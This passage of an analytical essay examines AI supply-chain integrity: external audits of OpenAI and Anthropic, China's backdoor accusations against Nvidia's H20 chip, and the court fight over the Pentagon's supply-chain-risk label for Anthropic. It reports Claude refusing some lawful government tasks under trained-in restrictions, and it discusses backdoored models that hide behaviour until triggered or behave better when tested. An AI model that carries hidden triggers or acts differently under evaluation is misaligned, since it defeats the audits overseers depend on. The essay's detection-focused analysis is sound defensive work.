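| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; redactions in set categories under the October terms, but of any non-public information in the November assessment |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Models that undermine alignment or controls | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
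| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and monitoring | Redactions of confidential information, possible delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Written mainly for OpenAI, with some findings published |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a sensible way to avoid errors, but it would be awkward in a tampering case, where the first sign might be an employee's account of something strange. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

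The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models matters for a similar reason. A backdoor in an unreleased model could spread to its successors before the public used the original model. However, the complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management see the findings, which would be useful if an executive were the suspect.

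OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists but sees it as a retreat from Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027.

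The published descriptions of these four projects don't mention tampering by staff, intruders or suppliers, but the assessors may see training data, source code and checkpoints, much as the successful teams in Marks's experiment did. An assessor might come across a backdoor while looking for something else, but it would be better to make checking for tampering part of the job. For example, METR could ask for the data and approval records behind one randomly chosen post-training run and check that they account for the final weights.

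### Auditing the process and auditing the model

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before then, including by poisoning its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual during it.

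An audit of the process can find integrity problems that leave no visible trace in the model's behaviour. An auditor might discover that someone switched off the approval rule for an hour, or that a checkpoint's hash changed between two stages of training. But the audit relies on accurate records, and an attacker with full control may have falsified them. EY's audit of how Apple prepares its servers was a process audit.

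An audit of the model doesn't depend on the company's records in the same way, but the auditor has to find the inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour among an enormous number of possible ones. An auditor who does both kinds of audit can use records of who supplied which data to decide where to look for triggers, and can use odd behaviour in the model to decide which records to read.

An auditor who has approved a model also needs to know that customers get the same one. The auditor can hash the weights they examined, and a customer can compare that hash with an attested report from the server. Some demonstrated backdoors appear only on certain hardware, so the auditor should test the model with the chips, software and settings that customers will use.

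### One company to ask, and one that can refuse

A thorough audit can be much simpler when the developer is vertically integrated, meaning that it owns many stages of its supply chain. A single agreement can then cover the chip designs, the data centre, the training code and the staff. When these are spread across several companies, the auditor needs permission from each, and a chip maker may have no reason to open its files for an audit of another company's model.

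As an example with invented numbers, suppose an auditor needs records from five stages, and each company independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to provide all the records it holds. If five companies own one stage each, the chance of getting all the records is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If one company owns all five, the chance is 80%. But the auditor is also more likely to get no records from a single owner, with a 20% chance compared with 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, for five separate companies.

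A company with something to hide is more likely to refuse an auditor access. Integration therefore seems to help an auditor most when the developer is honest and an outsider or a junior employee did the tampering. It is a disadvantage when the developer's leadership is responsible, because nobody else has the evidence. A contract or law that guarantees access would reduce this problem, but the developer could still hand over incomplete records.

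An auditor can find gaps in a developer's records by comparing them with records kept by other companies. A cloud provider records how many chips a developer rented and for how long, so its bills could reveal a training run missing from the developer's list. If the developer owns the data centre, both sets of records come from the developer, and the auditor would need another source, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings. Those could reveal a large secret run but not a short round of fine-tuning.

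## Two governments and suppliers they did not trust: Nvidia in China, Anthropic in the United States

An audit covers a product as it is on the day of inspection, but a customer may worry more about what the supplier could do to it later. China's internet regulator raised this worry about Nvidia in July 2025, and the US Defense Department raised it about Anthropic in early 2026. Both companies denied that they could remotely control products they had delivered, and neither government published a test that contradicted them.

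### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). The US government restricted its sale anyway in April 2025, then relented in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and submit relevant materials, CTV News reported.

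The regulator gave little evidence for this, judging by the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It mentioned serious security issues that had recently come to light but did not describe them. It also said that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and that American AI experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies mature. It did not name the experts or publish any test results.

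Caixin understood the regulator to mean that the H20 had these features built in, but the translated statement does not say that. The technology could be mature without being in the H20. Pan Helin, who advises China's industry ministry, also spoke conditionally, describing what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks" (CTILS's *Experts* (2025)).

Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The words "should not" were partly aimed at American politicians who wanted such controls. The denial proves little, since a company with a secret backdoor would also deny it. But Nvidia would probably lose customers all over the world if a backdoor were confirmed, so it had a strong reason not to add one voluntarily.

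### American proposals to track exported chips

US lawmakers wanted to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips into China. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a lawmaker's proposal that combined location checks with boot restrictions, which prevent a chip from starting under certain conditions.

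A boot restriction gives someone control over a chip, whereas a location check only shows where it is. If a chip needed a valid licence to start, whoever issued the licence could disable the chip by refusing to renew the licence. A Chinese customer would be as exposed as if the chip had a secret backdoor, even though Congress would have passed the requirement openly.

The proposals suggest what American law might one day require of newer chips or firmware updates, but they are not evidence about the H20, which was on sale before anyone introduced them. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators see where their GPUs are, partly by measuring network delays. This supports the regulator's claim that the tracking technology was mature, but not the claim about remote shutdown.

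### The move to Chinese chips

In August 2025 the US government agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips.

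The policy was not consistent. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip from the same family as the H20. Reuters reported in January 2026 that China had first told customs officers to block the H200 and then approved purchases by several large companies. That approval would be strange if officials had found a backdoor in the H20 a few months earlier. The regulator does not appear to have published any findings about the H20 since the summons.

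Security could still explain part of the policy. A government that fears sabotage has reason to keep foreign chips out of state data centres and sensitive work while letting commercial companies buy them. Discouraging commercial companies from buying a second chip, about which nobody had made a public accusation, looks more like industrial policy, because Huawei or another Chinese chip company might win the orders Nvidia loses.

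China also had a better-documented reason to avoid American chips. Washington might block their sale, as it had just done with the H20 for about three months. Using Chinese chips reduces this risk, but it is a risk to supply and is separate from whether the chips have been tampered with.

Chinese chips are easier for the Chinese government to verify than Nvidia's, though not necessarily for anyone else. The government can order Huawei to hand over its layout files and firmware source code, and can put inspectors in a Chinese factory. It can't do either with Nvidia and TSMC. Inspectors could use the layout files to check a sample of chips against the design, although leading AI chips are too large to check thoroughly. Chinese officials don't appear to have published the results of any such inspection.

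A private Chinese company that buys from Huawei gets none of this access. It trades the risk of American interference for the risk of Chinese interference, which it may well prefer, but it has no more evidence about the chip. Buyers outside China also lack that evidence, and they have less reason to prefer the Chinese risk. Chips sold as Chinese can also contain foreign parts. When TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2025, it found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. For almost everyone except the Chinese state, then, the main advantage of a domestic chip is a more acceptable maker.

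### The contract dispute over Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with an agreement about how Anthropic's models could be used. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude Gov for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

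In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that no supplier would ever have a veto over the military.

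Matters got worse in January 2026, when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, wrote that this raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

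On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, an order the government later admitted had no basis in law.

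### Two laws and two definitions

The Pentagon used two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
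| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws allow exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They are rarely used, and Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported case before Anthropic's.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's designation under § 3252 and the orders from Trump and Hegseth were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

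Much of her ruling concerns what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. In the four-page memo that supplied the entire reasoning for the designation, Michael warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic altering or disabling Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, or read the Pentagon's prompts. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version and decide when to start using it.

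The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still said Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risks of updates, and by the summer the government said it feared that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Lin replied that many other technology suppliers could also put something harmful into an update. The government had audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any.

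To explain why the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic in particular, Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took this as direct evidence of retaliation. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to the intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with Anthropic.

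Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the Washington case, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). A commander does need to know beforehand whether a tool will work as instructed. But Anthropic's ban on the two uses was a contract term, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it on the Pentagon's systems.

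On technical grounds, Lin seems too confident in the Pentagon's tests, though the government gave her no evidence against them. The tests imitate real tasks and compare Claude's answers with those of people and earlier models. They would probably reveal a model that often refused military work, but they could miss a backdoored model that behaves normally until it meets a trigger, which researchers have repeatedly built. It was reasonable to fear a poisoned update in general, but the government had no particular reason to expect one from Anthropic.

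### The appeals court's ruling

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the separate designation under § 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The question about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

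The majority read the law's phrase "otherwise manipulate" broadly enough to cover this. It accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic pointed out that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company still shapes each new version and that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". It also accepted Hegseth's choice of a complete break, because checking how every contractor used Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

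On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. There is evidence for both courts' readings. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, which supports the appeals court. But Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press as increasing the risk, which is hard to explain if only the contract mattered. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

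Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words like "sabotage" and so should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean to punish a contractor for openly enforcing limits on how customers use its product. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

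Henderson's reading is closer to what security specialists mean by integrity, since Anthropic had been open about its restrictions and had negotiated over them for months. The majority's reading instead protects the buyer's confidence that a product will do whatever the buyer lawfully asks. A military has good reasons to want that confidence, but a model that refuses some lawful requests can still be exactly what its makers say it is.

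On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. CCIA, a trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

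### Evidence that could have narrowed the disputes

China and the Pentagon both objected to power that a supplier might keep over a product after selling it. Nvidia writes and signs the firmware for its chips, and Anthropic trains every new version of Claude. Technical measures could have limited this power or made it easier to observe.

For Claude, the simplest measure is to freeze the weights. The Pentagon could record the hash of each version it approves and use attestation on guarded machines to check that its cloud providers are still running that version. This would address the fear that the model could be changed in the middle of an operation. The evidence in the California case suggests that the Pentagon already had most of this protection. A contract could add the right to keep using an approved version after a dispute, so that Anthropic couldn't withdraw it.

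Katsas was right that the military would not want to use an ageing model for years. But the military could keep the old version while it examined the new one, which weakens the case for urgently excluding the supplier.

The Pentagon could detect even rare wrongful refusals by testing the new version. If that version wrongly refuses one military request in a thousand, the chance of seeing no refusals in 10,000 varied requests is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%. Finding no refusals would not rule out a backdoor, which inspectors could miss even with access to Anthropic's weights, training data and approval records.

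Chinese engineers could have run H20 chips on a network with no outside connection and recorded everything the chips tried to send. This would have revealed any routine location reports and blocked a shutdown command from outside, but it would not have stopped a timer already in the chip. If a chip accepted new firmware only when Nvidia and the customer had each signed it with their own key, Nvidia could not change the firmware alone. The customer would still need to know what was in the firmware before signing, and the second signature would not protect against a backdoor in the circuitry.

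Nvidia and the regulator could also have inspected the firmware and a few chips together. Huawei accepted a similar arrangement in Britain. From 2010 it paid for a centre where security-cleared staff examined its telecoms equipment, and a board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later oversaw the work. The staff found serious flaws, which British officials blamed on poor engineering rather than the Chinese state. For years, the centre's staff struggled to confirm that the source code they reviewed matched the software in the equipment. In 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks anyway, after American sanctions forced the company to change its chip suppliers.

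China feared the American government more than it feared Nvidia. Even if a joint inspection had found nothing, Congress could still have required boot restrictions in the next chip, and Nvidia could not have promised that it wouldn't. Only an agreement between the two governments, or a supplier outside American control, could have dealt with that risk.

The Pentagon could likewise have had perfect proof that nobody had tampered with Claude and still have disagreed with Anthropic about autonomous weapons and surveillance. Replacing Anthropic with a company that accepts "all lawful uses" settles that disagreement in the Pentagon's favour, but the replacement model is no easier to check for backdoors, because that company also trains each new version itself.
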